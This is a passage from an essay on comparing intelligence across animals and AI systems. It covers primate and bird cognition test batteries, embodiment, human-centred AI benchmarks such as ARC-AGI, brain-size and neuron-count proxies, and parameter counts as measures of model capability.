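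One likely cause of the parrots' poor results is that guessing was rewarded too often. A parrot that pecks at random between two cups gets food half the time, so attention can at most double the food it gets. With nine cups, attention could increase it ninefold. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory test when experimenters raised the number of containers from two to nine, even though the task was harder in theory. The parrots also had to choose with their beaks, which may have made it difficult to resist pecking at whatever was closest.

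Ravens did much better. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*). The birds' performance barely changed over that year. Pika and colleagues concluded that the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans in everything except spatial tasks.

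Calling the ravens "on a par" with chimpanzees is generous, because the published estimates imply that a chimpanzee's odds of success were about 4.5 times a raven's on spatial tasks and 1.5 times on causal ones. The confidence interval for the causal figure runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so a sample of eight ravens was too small to distinguish equality from a substantial gap. The adapted battery also left out the stick task, and the ravens took the tests up to four times.

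The people running the tests may also have affected the results. Two people who had raised the ravens from chicks tested them, whereas the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters who hadn't raised them and four unfamiliar assistants. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have scored poorly on the spatial tests because they saw the experimenter as a rival for the food, since ravens hide food and steal each other's stores. They also cite research in which young ravens followed the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old, but took another seven weeks to follow a human's.

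### Does the battery measure what it claims?

Developers of human intelligence tests regularly check whether their tests are valid and reliable. Schubiger and colleagues found that researchers had rarely done this for primate tests. There is some evidence of reliability, meaning that a test gives similar results when repeated. When one team retested chimpanzees on 13 of the battery's tasks after two years, the animals' overall performance was fairly stable. But a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. In the original study, bolder apes did better on the physical tasks. Temperament is also fairly stable over time, so it could partly explain why scores were stable.

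The scales are also in some doubt. Pika and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the children's and chimpanzees' original scores that examined how performance on different tasks was correlated. It didn't support the division into physical and social abilities, though it found a separate spatial ability.

Schubiger and colleagues consider three explanations for the odd results across species. The species may not differ in ability, as Macphail argued. Small differences in task design may have hidden real differences. Or the tasks may have been so easy that every species did well, or so hard that nearly all failed. They think the first explanation is unlikely, given other research on these animals. This argument is strong for the parrots, because parrots in other laboratories have succeeded at following hidden food, but it is weaker as a reason to reject equal ability across species in general, because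 much of the other research has had the same problems.

Their example of a task that was too easy is also doubtful. They say that all primates from lemurs to great apes did very well at remembering which cups held food. But the three lemur species scored between 54 and 67 per cent, against 95 for chimpanzees and 85 for orangutans, so the task did separate the species. The stick task is a better example of the opposite problem, a task that is too hard, because among the primates only great apes could do it regularly.

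Schubiger and colleagues recommend validating each task in one species before trying it on close relatives and then on more distant ones. They also favour reversal learning, the task Bitterman used to compare fish with rats. Every animal has to reach the same standard before the first reversal, so one that finds the original task easier has less of an advantage. They conclude that noncognitive factors are a minor problem if experimenters control for them and test only animals that are paying attention.

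### Studying each species in its own terms

Humans would still choose the tasks in a better-controlled battery. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) object to the assumption behind such batteries that cognition is a single package of skills with humans at the top. They argue that each skill evolves in response to particular demands, so a species can excel at one skill and be poor at another, even if the two go together in humans.

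Bräuer and colleagues use pointing as their main example. In many experiments, a person points at a container with food in it and the animal has to choose it. Dogs do this well and most apes do it badly. Bräuer and colleagues find the apes' failure unsurprising. Apes compete for food, so they have little reason to expect anyone to tell them where it is, and humans play no part in their natural lives, whereas dogs have been bred to live with people. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks, so neither species is simply cleverer.

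Bräuer and colleagues want researchers to study skills that matter to the species being tested, in situations it normally encounters and through senses it normally uses. They also want more research on skills at which animals outperform humans. *More Than One Cognition*, a summary of their argument from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, mentions cases in navigation, pattern recognition, statistical reasoning and waiting for a reward. A test battery built from those skills could rank humans near the bottom.

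Giving each species its own test makes scores even harder to compare than adapting a single test does. Natural tasks can also make a narrow adaptation look like a broad ability. A bird that remembers thousands of food stores may be no better than other birds at remembering anything else. Schubiger and colleagues call this a trade-off, because tasks have to be abstract enough to reveal any general ability but natural enough for each animal to understand and handle. Even Bräuer and colleagues see some use in unnatural tasks. A chimpanzee that learns to communicate with symbols on a board shows how flexible chimpanzees can be, though not how they normally communicate.

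### Bodies and senses as part of cognition

All these proposals assume that an animal's cognition is separate from its eyes, hands or beak, so that a careful experimenter can adjust for the body and measure cognition alone. Barton and Barrett argue instead that bodies and senses are part of how an animal thinks, so controlling for them removes some of what the experimenter wanted to study.

An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, which can taste what they touch and continue to explore after amputation. It is hard to say how much of an octopus's problem-solving would remain after adjusting for its arms. In one study, experimenters performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of primate. How well a species predicted the outcome depended on how far its thumbs could move against its fingers, which suggests that the animals used their own hands to understand the experimenters' hand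 movements.

One of Barton and Barrett's examples is the A-not-B test for human babies. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, sees it hidden in a second, and often still reaches for the first. Psychologists have taken this error as a sign that the baby doesn't yet understand that objects continue to exist when hidden. But a baby who fails can pass if an experimenter attaches weights to its arms at the right moment or stands it up. Barton and Barrett conclude that the understanding belongs to the whole baby, including its body, and is not an idea stored in its brain.

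The result also fits the ordinary distinction between competence and performance. The baby may know where the toy is but reach for the old place out of a habit that the weights disrupt. Firestone's example of babies who stare at a floating object supports this reading, since they show some understanding of objects without using their hands. The experiment doesn't settle whether body and cognition can be separated, but it does show that a test designed to measure understanding can't be assumed to measure only that.

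If Barton and Barrett are right, even perfectly adapted tests for an octopus, a crow and a child would not measure the same ability, because the three would share no ability that was independent of their bodies. They also object to treating cognition as something that could run on any suitable hardware, including a computer. Their view is a minority position, and nobody has shown that it holds for every ability. It seems most convincing for skills that depend on reaching, grasping or moving, and least convincing for skills such as comparing two numbers.

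### Human standards for AI

People who study AI have often held that a machine could have the same abilities as a person despite being built differently. But human standards can still distort their judgement. In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for defining a mental ability by what humans do while also exaggerating how well humans do it. For example, someone might say that a chatbot doesn't understand the word "game" because it can't give a definition that covers every game, even though most people can't give one either.

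The best way to avoid overestimating human performance is to test some humans. More than three quarters of the children who took the Primate Cognition Test Battery failed the task with the stick, and on average the children followed a person's gaze on only 45 per cent of trials. An experimenter who assumed children would do both perfectly would have judged the apes too harshly. AI systems can be misjudged in the same way on benchmarks such as V*, whose published human score was far higher than any score Kang and colleagues' participants achieved.

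Millière and Rathkopf call a related mistake mechanistic chauvinism. People make it when they accept that a model gets the right answers but deny that it has the ability, merely because it doesn't work them out as a human would. Its counterpart is auxiliary oversight, where people wrongly dismiss a model because of its failures.

Millière and Rathkopf would accept that a model is competent at a task even if its method is unfamiliar to humans, as long as the method is general and flexible. Suppose a model adds numbers in groups of three digits, carrying from one group to the next. No child learns this method at school, but they would count the model as competent at addition because the method works for numbers of any length. They would not say the same of a model that had memorised a huge table of sums, since it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table.

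In Mitchell's experiments with ConceptARC, Gemini sometimes solved a puzzle by using the numbers that stood for colours. It would be chauvinistic to dismiss this method because people don't use it. A tester could instead check how general it is by randomly changing which number stands for each colour. If the model still solved the puzzles, its method would be more general than it looked. If its accuracy fell sharply, there would be a good reason to discount the original success, regardless of whether the method resembled a human one.

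One argument for using human cognition as the yardstick is that humans are the only clear example of thinking in language, and language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with humans. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of treating human abilities as templates for a search, not as conditions that everything else must meet. Defining memory as something that happens in neurons, for example, would rule out computers without any experiment. Barton and Barrett would say that the template approach sets biology aside too quickly. The two sides disagree about how much of an ability remains when one describes it without the body or hardware that produces it, and test scores alone are unlikely to settle that.

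### Exams and easy puzzles

Many AI benchmarks consist of exam questions that are difficult for most people. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI, and designed its puzzles so that people could solve them without special knowledge. The puzzles rely on concepts that people grasp in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

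Easy puzzles are chosen because they can expose some failures that exams miss. Exams are designed to tell people apart. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that human assessments can ignore abilities that nearly all adults share. A law exam, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate can find a chair or follow a conversation. Such abilities can't be taken for granted in an AI system, so it may score highly on the exam and still fail in ways that no human lawyer would.

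ARC-AGI has had three main versions. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent on the first in December 2024, within the competition's limit on computing costs. The second version, released in March 2025, had harder puzzles. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts, but leading models at first scored below 10 per cent. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. Models scored near zero at first, but later that year GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves.

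The human baseline for the games is 100 per cent because at least two people solved each one. The test was chosen because it was easy for people but not for machines. By late 2026, it no longer clearly separated the two, at least when the machine could retain its own reasoning.

ARC-AGI is as human-centred as any exam, because its designers kept only the problems people could solve. This rule can give two equally capable systems different scores. Suppose a person and a model can each solve 50 of 100 problems, with 25 in common. On a test of only the problems the person solved, the person scores 100 per cent and the model 50. Using only the problems the model solved reverses the scores.

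Chollet has argued that general AI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. This is a sensible way to look for human abilities that AI lacks, but as a definition of general intelligence it is one-sided because it considers only tasks that people find easy. Many tasks are easy for a computer and hard for people, such as recalling facts from thousands of fields, and few would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

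### Borrowing tests from animal research

Tests for AI can also come from experiments on animals. The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which an agent looks for food among walls, ramps and other objects. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and colleagues launched it with a competition in 2019. Its tasks include going round a transparent barrier, remembering where food has gone when it is out of sight, and pushing an object to reach a reward. None requires language, so children and very different kinds of AI can try the same tasks.

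In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents from the competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation and both did badly on tasks that involved tools, but the children were much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let language models control the agent by looking at images and writing simple movement commands. Models such as GPT-4o could complete some of the tasks without any training in the arena, but children still did better. These models are too old to show how current ones would do.

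Everyone in the arena controls the same simulated body, which avoids one difficulty with real animals. But the body isn't equally natural to all of them. To a child, it is a character in a video game, and the child brings years of experience with real walls and objects. The agents in the competition had learnt to act only in the arena, while the language models had learnt mostly from text and pictures. Taking tasks from animal research doesn't remove the human element either, since people designed those tasks too. Two of the three examples above, detours and hidden objects, are also standard tests for human infants. The arena does, however, test everyday physical abilities that exams leave out.

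### When the human standard is the right one

Human-centred tests are appropriate when the question is whether an AI system can do human work. A hospital that wants help with reading scans needs to know how the system compares with its radiologists. Abilities found in other animals, such as a pigeon's navigation, are irrelevant to that decision. The standard comes from the job, so it would be the same for any candidate, human or not.

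A test for a job has to cover what the work requires, including the parts that employers never mention because every human applicant can do them. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important basic abilities such as memory, attention and understanding other people were to their work. They then compared the answers with the strengths and weaknesses of six AI systems. They present the results as a way to choose promising uses for a trial, not as a replacement for the trial. Their scores measure how well a system's strengths match the abilities that matter most to a task, but not whether the system is good enough to do it.

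A system that passes a test built around human abilities can do some of the work that people do, but it may not do it in the same way, or cope as well as a person if the work changes. The result also can't show how its general capability ranks against a person's. A test of office work would give the same score to two systems that do every office task equally well, even if one of them could also predict the shapes of proteins or find its way across an ocean.

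## Brain size and neuron number as measures of intelligence

Researchers can measure animals' brains instead of testing their behaviour. An animal's score on a behavioural test can depend on whether it is hungry, trusts the experimenter or has fingers, but these factors don't change the weight of its brain. Zoologists can also estimate brain volume from an empty skull, so they can include species that nobody has tested. If some measure of the brain tracked intelligence in every animal, researchers could compare a crow and a chimpanzee on one scale without designing a test that was fair to both.

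Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, identifies two persistent problems with this idea: how to measure a brain, and how to compare cognitive abilities between species. The two are connected, because researchers have often chosen between brain measures by checking which one ranks the cleverest animals highest, which requires a way to compare cognitive abilities between species in the first place.

### Weight, ratio and encephalization

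The simplest measure is brain weight. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, at up to 8 kg, according to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kg and a human's about 1.5 kg.

Dividing brain weight by body weight replaces whales and elephants at the top of the list with small animals. BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?* gives 2.0 per cent for humans and 2.7 per cent for marmosets, small monkeys not known for being especially intelligent. A tree shrew's brain makes up 10 per cent of its body weight, according to the UC San Diego lecture notes *Cetacean Brains*. Small animals rank high because brain weight increases more slowly than body weight from smaller species to larger ones.

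In the 1970s, Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced a measure that allows for this. The encephalization quotient (EQ) compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in a typical mammal of the same body weight. With brain mass *E* and body mass *P*, both in grams, a common version is

$$EQ = \frac{E}{0.12\,P^{2/3}}$$

The exponent means that an animal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy. The reasoning is that an animal needs some of its brain to run its body, and any excess is available for more complex and flexible behaviour.

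The northern minke whale weighs 6.76 tonnes on average, or 6,760,000 g. Raising that to the power 2/3 gives about 35,750, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 4,290 g. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual brain mass of 2,684 g for one whale, so its encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual to expected brain mass, is about 0.63. A 75 kg person has an expected brain mass of 213 g and an actual one of about 1,500 g, which gives an EQ of 7. The whale's brain is nearly twice as heavy as the person's, but its EQ is about one-eleventh as high. Dogs and cats have EQs of 1.0 to 1.2, and rats, rabbits and oxen 0.4 to 0.5, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS.

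EQ depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected brain size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the human brain is seven times as large as expected for a mammal of human size, but only three times as large as expected for a primate. EQ also falls when an animal gains weight and its brain stays the same size. If a monkey became 50 per cent heavier in a zoo, its EQ would fall by about 24 per cent.

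The most damaging objection to EQ was that it ranks some animals in the wrong order. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. African elephants have an EQ of 1.3, close to that of a camel or a squirrel. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) consider this hard to reconcile with how elephants behave.

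### Counting neurons

If neurons are the brain's basic processing units, it makes sense to count them. Brain weight is a poor guide to their number, because the relation between the two differs across lineages. Herculano-Houzel (2013), in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, explains that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. There is therefore no reason to expect a cow and a chimpanzee to have similar numbers of neurons, even though both have brains of about 400 g.

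Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a quick way to count neurons, called the isotropic fractionator. The researchers cut a brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, floating in liquid. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count those in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons to measure what share of the cells are neurons.

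The table compares three species on five measures. The elephant's percentage assumes a body of about five tonnes.

| Measure | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight (kg) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Brain as share of body weight (%) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| EQ | 7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Neurons in whole brain (billions) | 86 | 257 | 57 |
| Neurons in cortex (billions) | 16.3 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

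The elephant ranks first by both brain weight and number of neurons in the whole brain, while the human ranks last by weight and second by neuron number. The human ranks first on the other three measures, although a marmoset's brain makes up a larger share of its body weight than the brain of any of the three species. The two neuron counts give different rankings because 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement and also contributes to thinking.

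Researchers can disagree even about the number of neurons in one structure. An earlier team used stereology, which estimates a total from counts in thin slices of tissue, and put the minke whale's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons, four times the newer figure. The same method gave the pilot whale over 37 billion, more than twice the human number, whereas Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted about 3 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high figures to too little sampling. They processed every part of the right half of their whale's brain, including 148 blocks of cortex, and doubled the result. Their count was thorough, but it covers only one whale, and nobody is likely to repeat it on many more.

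### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, compared brain size with behaviour across 36 species, from gerbils to elephants. Fifty-eight scientists tested 567 animals. One of the two tasks was the A-not-B test, with hidden food instead of a toy. In the other, an animal learned to take food out of an opaque tube through its open ends, and the experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one. The animal passed if it went round to an end and failed if it bumped into the front while reaching straight for the food.

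Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores. Brain volume relative to body size had no significant effect across all 36 species. It did predict scores among primates, but less strongly than absolute volume. Yong (2014) reports in *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* that absolute volume and dietary variety together explained about 82 per cent of the variation among primates. Group size explained none of it, which surprised the team. Richard Byrne, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, told Yong that the result made sense because a computer's power depends on the number of its components, not the size of its case.

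Other researchers doubted that the tasks measured self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, reserves the term for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later, and neither task offered that choice. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, examined another team's data from five "inhibition" tasks given to the same set of primate species. The scores fell into two clusters. One contained the A-not-B test and a test of waiting for a larger reward, and the other contained three tasks, including one similar to the tube task in which the animal reached round a transparent screen. The two tasks in the 36-species study may therefore measure different abilities.

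A correlation with brain size also doesn't show what causes the scores, because large brains usually come with large bodies. In a separate set of primate data, body size seemed to predict cognitive performance even better than brain size did, though nobody thinks a heavy body makes an animal clever. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, which reports this result, considers the data neither accurate nor comprehensive.

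Of the 36 species, 23 were primates and only seven were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the tube task with three species in the crow family in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The table compares their results with some of the earlier ones.

| Species | Correct (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
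| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89.0 |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although a jackdaw's brain is 94 times smaller. Yet when Kabadayi and colleagues pooled their birds with the seven species tested earlier, species with larger brains still tended to score higher. Brain volume can apparently predict scores among primates and among birds but not across the two groups, because a bird scores much higher than a primate with a brain of the same size. Used as a test of intelligence, brain volume therefore lacks measurement invariance between birds and primates.

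The tie between chimpanzees and ravens is weaker evidence of equal self-control than it seems, because the task can't separate species that reach the maximum score of 100 per cent, and only five ravens were tested. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had also all handled transparent objects before, while four of the seven original bird species improved over their ten trials, as if they were still learning that they couldn't reach through a clear surface. Some of the low scores that supported the link with brain size may have come from inexperience.

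### Why the correlations disagree

*Beyond Brain Size* (Logan, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that results like these will keep conflicting because correlating brain size with intelligence relies on several assumptions that are often false. These include the assumptions that researchers can measure brain size with negligible error, that the parts of a brain grow in proportion to the whole, that larger brains have more neurons, and that behaviour is an unambiguous guide to ability.

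The errors start with measuring the brain itself. The figure for a species' brain size may come from a few animals, often captive ones, or from skulls. In whales and dolphins, blood vessels and other tissue may fill from 8 to 65 per cent of the braincase, so of two 5-litre braincases, one could hold 4.6 litres of brain and the other 1.75 litres.

Measures of behaviour are worse. Researchers have correlated brain size with more than 50 traits, many of them stand-ins for the ability of interest. One is a species' number of recorded innovations, which are reports of it eating a new food or getting food in a new way. This number is supposed to reflect how flexibly individuals adapt to change. When Corina Logan tried to count innovations for New Caledonian crows, she couldn't tell when two uses of a tool were different enough to count separately. Many of the "innovations" were also things these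 crows do throughout their natural habitat, and were new only to the people watching. Species with many recorded innovations don't reliably do better on direct tests of flexibility.

Random error of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so it is unlikely to explain the strong one in the 36-species study. Errors that affect a whole group in the same direction are a bigger problem, because they can create a difference between groups where none exists. This could happen if skull measurements overestimate brain size in whales but not in monkeys, or if ornithologists report unusual feeding habits more readily than primatologists do.

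Logan and colleagues distinguish such errors, which they call noise, from interference, which arises because the parts of a brain and an animal's way of life all affect one another. Evolution can enlarge one brain region without changing total brain size much. Mice given the human version of a single gene involved in language, FOXP2, learned some tasks better, though their brains were no larger overall. Brain size may also relate to other traits differently in different lineages, in which case an average across them may not describe any of them. For example, mammals with relatively large brains tend to live longer, but lemurs and lorises show no significant link.

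Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains until the two lines differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size. The lines also differed in how well they learned, but nearly all the differences depended on the fish's sex or on the particular test. According to *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, breeding for brain size changes the number of neurons to match, so these results are also relevant to neuron counts. They suggest that a larger brain can help some fish with some tasks, but not that brain size or neuron number measures intelligence in general.

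Logan and colleagues recommend studying particular brain structures and particular behaviours in closely related species. They also point out that in machine learning a better algorithm can improve performance more than extra hardware does. Following their advice would probably produce more reliable biology, but researchers would have to give up comparing animals as distantly related as crows and apes, which brain measures were supposed to make possible.

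### How birds pack so much into a small brain

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, with columns of neurons running vertically through them. The neurons in a bird's pallium form dense clusters instead, but the *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring intelligent behaviour in animals describes evidence of layers and columns in the pallium's sensory areas. Both structures also rely heavily on the same type of excitatory neuron, which the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had.

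In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in bird brains. Parrots and songbirds, including crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Flight is a likely reason, because small, tightly packed neurons reduce the weight a bird has to carry.

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals have in the cortex. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98 and other birds 0.7, while mammals have 0.26 in the cortex, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. Of the neurons in these two structures, about 62 per cent are in the pallium in parrots, and about 21 per cent are in the cortex in a typical mammal.

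Neuron counts therefore make the success of ravens much less surprising than brain volume does, but they fit pigeons less well. According to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017), a raven has 17 times as many neurons in its pallium as a pigeon, and a blue macaw has 27 times as many. Yet pigeons can learn the matching rule as monkeys do, although a defender of neuron counts could point out that pigeons need more help.

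### Macaws, monkeys and 83 raters

Neuron counts let researchers ask whether one kind of brain produces more intelligence per neuron than another. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied this because the answer bears on how hard it is to design an intelligent system. If birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons are equally intelligent, evolution has produced at least two designs that work, and the amount of hardware may matter more than its arrangement. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared two parrots with two monkeys.

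| | Parrot | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Blue and yellow macaw, 3.1 billion | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion |
| Fewer neurons | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion |

The design separates the effect of neuron number from that of architecture. Both monkeys might outperform both parrots if monkeys had the better architecture, whereas the macaw and the squirrel monkey should perform equally well, and better than the other two, if only neuron number mattered. The rook, with 1.5 billion neurons, would also have matched the owl monkey in number, but using two parrots makes the pairs more alike because they are about as closely related to each other as the two monkeys are.

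No set of laboratory tests covered all four animals, so the study turned to their behaviour in the wild. Simon Reader and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2011, counting published reports of behaviours such as tool use and social learning in different primates. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, which Reader and colleagues took as evidence of a general factor in primates. The counts also correlated at 0.7 with the results of laboratory tests, so one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49). This is good agreement for two such different methods, but the comparison covered only primates, and counts of this kind have the weaknesses that Logan found in records of innovation.

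AI Impacts asked people to judge behaviour instead of counting reports. Its researcher Tegan McCaslin searched journals for observations of each animal and its close relatives, leaving out any that involved training or contact with people. She then summarised their behaviour, removing details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate where possible. Raters scored the "cognitive complexity" of each summary out of ten, then scored each domain of behaviour out of five for how much evidence of intelligence it provided. The domain scores served as weights.

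The 83 raters appear to have been 77 online workers who had understood the instructions and a six-person panel that included McCaslin. The panel used a long version with eight domains, and the workers used a shorter one with four. The table gives average differences on the ten-point scale, calculated from the workers' published results for the three domains that covered all four animals.

| Domain | More neurons minus fewer | Monkeys minus parrots |
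|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.65 | 0.05 |
| Navigation and choice of shelter | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Social life | 0.55 | −0.85 |

In the fourth domain, care of young, there was too little information about owl monkeys, and the other three animals scored about the same.

With the domains weighted by importance, the macaw and the squirrel monkey ranked above the two animals with fewer neurons, and neither bird nor primate brains had a clear advantage. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities. The panel mostly agreed, though it ranked the owl monkey clearly last.

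When the three domains in the table are weighted equally, the animals with more neurons lead by an average of 1.2 points, but almost all of that lead comes from tool use. McCaslin found no reports of tool use in wild owl monkeys or wild grey parrots, so she counted both species as not using tools. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Both species are also warier of unfamiliar objects than squirrel monkeys and macaws are, so they may be able to use tools but rarely pick up objects. Researchers have studied squirrel monkeys more than the others, which could explain some of the difference, but they haven't studied wild macaws any more closely than wild grey parrots.

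The tie between architectures is fragile for a different reason, which is that it depends on how the domains are weighted. Monkeys scored higher on navigation and parrots on social life. These differences nearly cancel, but giving social life much more weight would put parrots ahead. The choice of domains had a similar effect. The panel considered play one of the most informative domains, but 12 online workers in a pilot did not, so the final version dropped it as a separate domain.

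AI Impacts acknowledges other weaknesses. The raters were not experts on animals, and the summaries left out much of the context. Most of the information on grey parrots came from two sources by one author. Primatologists write at length about calls and their meanings, while ornithologists treated them more casually, so some apparent differences between the animals may reflect how researchers study and describe them. In support of the method, AI Impacts cites a study in which strangers rated people's intelligence after watching a short video of each person reading aloud. The ratings correlated at 0.38 with test scores. But people have a lifetime of practice judging one another and none judging owl monkeys. Nobody has checked whether the method works on species whose order is less doubtful, such as humans and chimpanzees.

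The study also matched the animals by the number of neurons in the whole brain. Parrots have a far larger share of their neurons in the pallium, so the macaw probably has more neurons there than the squirrel monkey has in its cortex. If those are the neurons that matter, equal performance would mean that the monkey achieves more per neuron.

### The circularity of proxies

Brain measures are attractive because nobody has behavioural scores that are comparable across distant species. But researchers can only find out whether a brain measure tracks intelligence by comparing it with behaviour. To show that neuron counts track intelligence across crows and apes, they would need a behavioural test that is fair to both, and they could use that test to compare the animals directly.

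People often check proxies for intelligence against their own impressions. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* recommends counts of cortical neurons because they match intuitions about which animals are clever "really beautifully". Such agreement is easy to find when there are many measures to choose from. If five unrelated measures each ranked three species at random, the chance that at least one would give the expected order is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 per cent. Real brain measures are correlated, which lowers the figure, but there are far more than five of them, which raises it.

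The elephant shows how expectations can shape a measure. Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which is about 256 billion in an elephant and 85 billion in a human. After counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that human cognitive superiority correlates with the number in the cortex alone. They had some grounds for excluding the cerebellum, since an elephant may use its extra neurons there to control its trunk or process very low sounds. It is also reasonable to assume that humans have greater cognitive abilities than elephants, but a measure chosen partly because of that assumption can't count as evidence for it.

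Test results can become part of the same circular reasoning. Elephants did badly in the 36-species study, despite having the largest brains in it. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may lack the cortical neurons that such tasks require, though she also jokes that they may have wanted something more challenging to do. Nobody has ruled out boredom, which is a contextual variable. If the neuron count is the reason for believing that the elephants failed for lack of ability, their failure can't also be evidence that neuron count measures intelligence.

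Checking a proxy within one lineage is more defensible, because close relatives can take the same tests with fewer adjustments. But such a check may not identify which measure matters. Rössler and Auersperg report that innovation in birds correlates with absolute brain size, relative brain size and the number of neurons in the pallium, so the check would support all three. A proxy that works in one lineage may also fail in another. Brain volume predicted scores on the tube task well among primates, but jackdaws matched the great apes with much smaller brains.

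Researchers could make the check stricter by choosing bird species whose brains weigh the same but differ in neuron number, and predicting which species will do better before testing them. If the predictions held for many pairs and many tasks, neuron number would be a good proxy among birds. To extend it to mammals, researchers would still have to find out whether a bird and a mammal with equal neuron counts have equal ability, which requires a test fair to both.

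## Parameters, training compute and prediction error as measures of AI capability

Developers can measure several quantities for a language model without setting it any tasks. These include its parameter count (how many numbers training adjusts), its training compute (how much arithmetic training takes) and its prediction error (how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen). None of these depends on how a prompt is worded. As with neuron counts and other brain measures, though, researchers can use them to judge capability only if somebody has checked them against tests.

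### Parameters

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters or by the number it uses for each token. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active number roughly determines how much arithmetic each token takes. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so R1 is larger than a dense model with 405 billion parameters by total count, but smaller than one with 70 billion by active count.

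Distillation further weakens the link between size and ability. Developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can give the student abilities it probably wouldn't have learned from ordinary text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to teach models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to reason in a similar way.

Size seems to track some abilities better than others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated separate abilities for 15 language models from three families. Knowledge depended mostly on size, which makes sense if a model has to store facts in its parameters. Logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and social understanding improved in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

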